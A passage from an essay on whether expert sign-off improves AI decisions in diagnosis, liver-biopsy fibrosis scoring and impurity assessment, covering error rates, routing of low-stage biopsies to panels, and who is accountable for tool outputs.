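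Assuming that her errors are independent of the AI's probably overstates how many of its errors she could correct, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for physicians too. The number would then be lower than six. For the emergency cases, where the gap is smaller, the same calculation gives about nine.

The physicians in the study, however, had to find a diagnosis themselves, and checking one can be much easier. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order the test that confirms it, or notice that the patient has never been to the only region where it occurs. The physicians' 36 per cent accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well they would review an AI's diagnosis. The study tested the AI alone and the physician alone, two of the four arrangements, so it doesn't show whether sign-off would help. The physicians were also generalists, and specialists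 might have done better on cases in their own field.

### What a weaker judge can add

An expert who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result if she makes different errors and someone can tell in advance where she is better. PathAI's fibrosis data suggest that the stage the tool assigns could help identify such cases. The panel disagreed with 63 per cent of the reviewed tool's scores (119 of 188) when the tool gave stage 0 or 1, compared with 30 per cent when it gave stage 2, 3 or 4.

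A trial could therefore send every biopsy with a score of 0 or 1 to a panel, which could change the score by one stage. The panel would see 13 per cent of the biopsies and 24 per cent of the errors. Selecting biopsies this way requires only the tool's output, not a measure of its confidence. But the pattern comes from trials with very few patients at stage 0, so someone would have to confirm it on new biopsies before relying on it.

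Experts may also know something the AI doesn't. If the toxicologist has heard that the plant switched to a different solvent last week, she can stop an error that a better mutagenicity model wouldn't prevent. That is a good reason to involve her, though it is often better to give the agent access to the plant's change records. The expert's advantage can be temporary, as it was with the boronic acids that mutagenicity software once missed. It should last longer when the knowledge is hard to write down, such as a pathologist's sense that a slide looks wrong.

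New kinds of cases are another reason to keep experts involved. Pulaski and colleagues warn that a drug that works in a new way could challenge the algorithm, and they cite this as a reason for pathologists to review its results. Experts can struggle with new cases too. Because the risk is highest when something changes, a sponsor could have a panel score the first hundred biopsies from a trial of a new type of drug, compare the panel's scores with the tool's, and then decide how much review the rest need. That would be a better test than a single pathologist who sees the tool's scores first and can reject only large errors.

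The last argument for sign-off is that someone has to answer for the decision, even if their review doesn't make it more accurate. The FDA states that pathologists using AIM-NASH are "fully responsible for final interpretation". Yet for any one feature, a pathologist would have given a score one point different from the tool's in 15 to 22 per cent of cases, and can't change the tool's score. The pathologist is then responsible for a score they would not have chosen. Crootof and colleagues argue that responsibility is fair only where a person has the power to decide.

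It would be fairer to hold her accountable for what she controls: the quality of the slides, the diagnosis and the rejection of large errors. The company running the trial would be accountable for the choice of tool and its accuracy on small differences. The EMA already places some of this responsibility on drug companies by requiring them to document the tool's performance, and any changes to it, when they apply to market a drug. The company with the impurity agent could likewise make the toxicologist accountable for the classifications she has examined, and the quality unit accountable for the evidence that the others are safe to use without her review.
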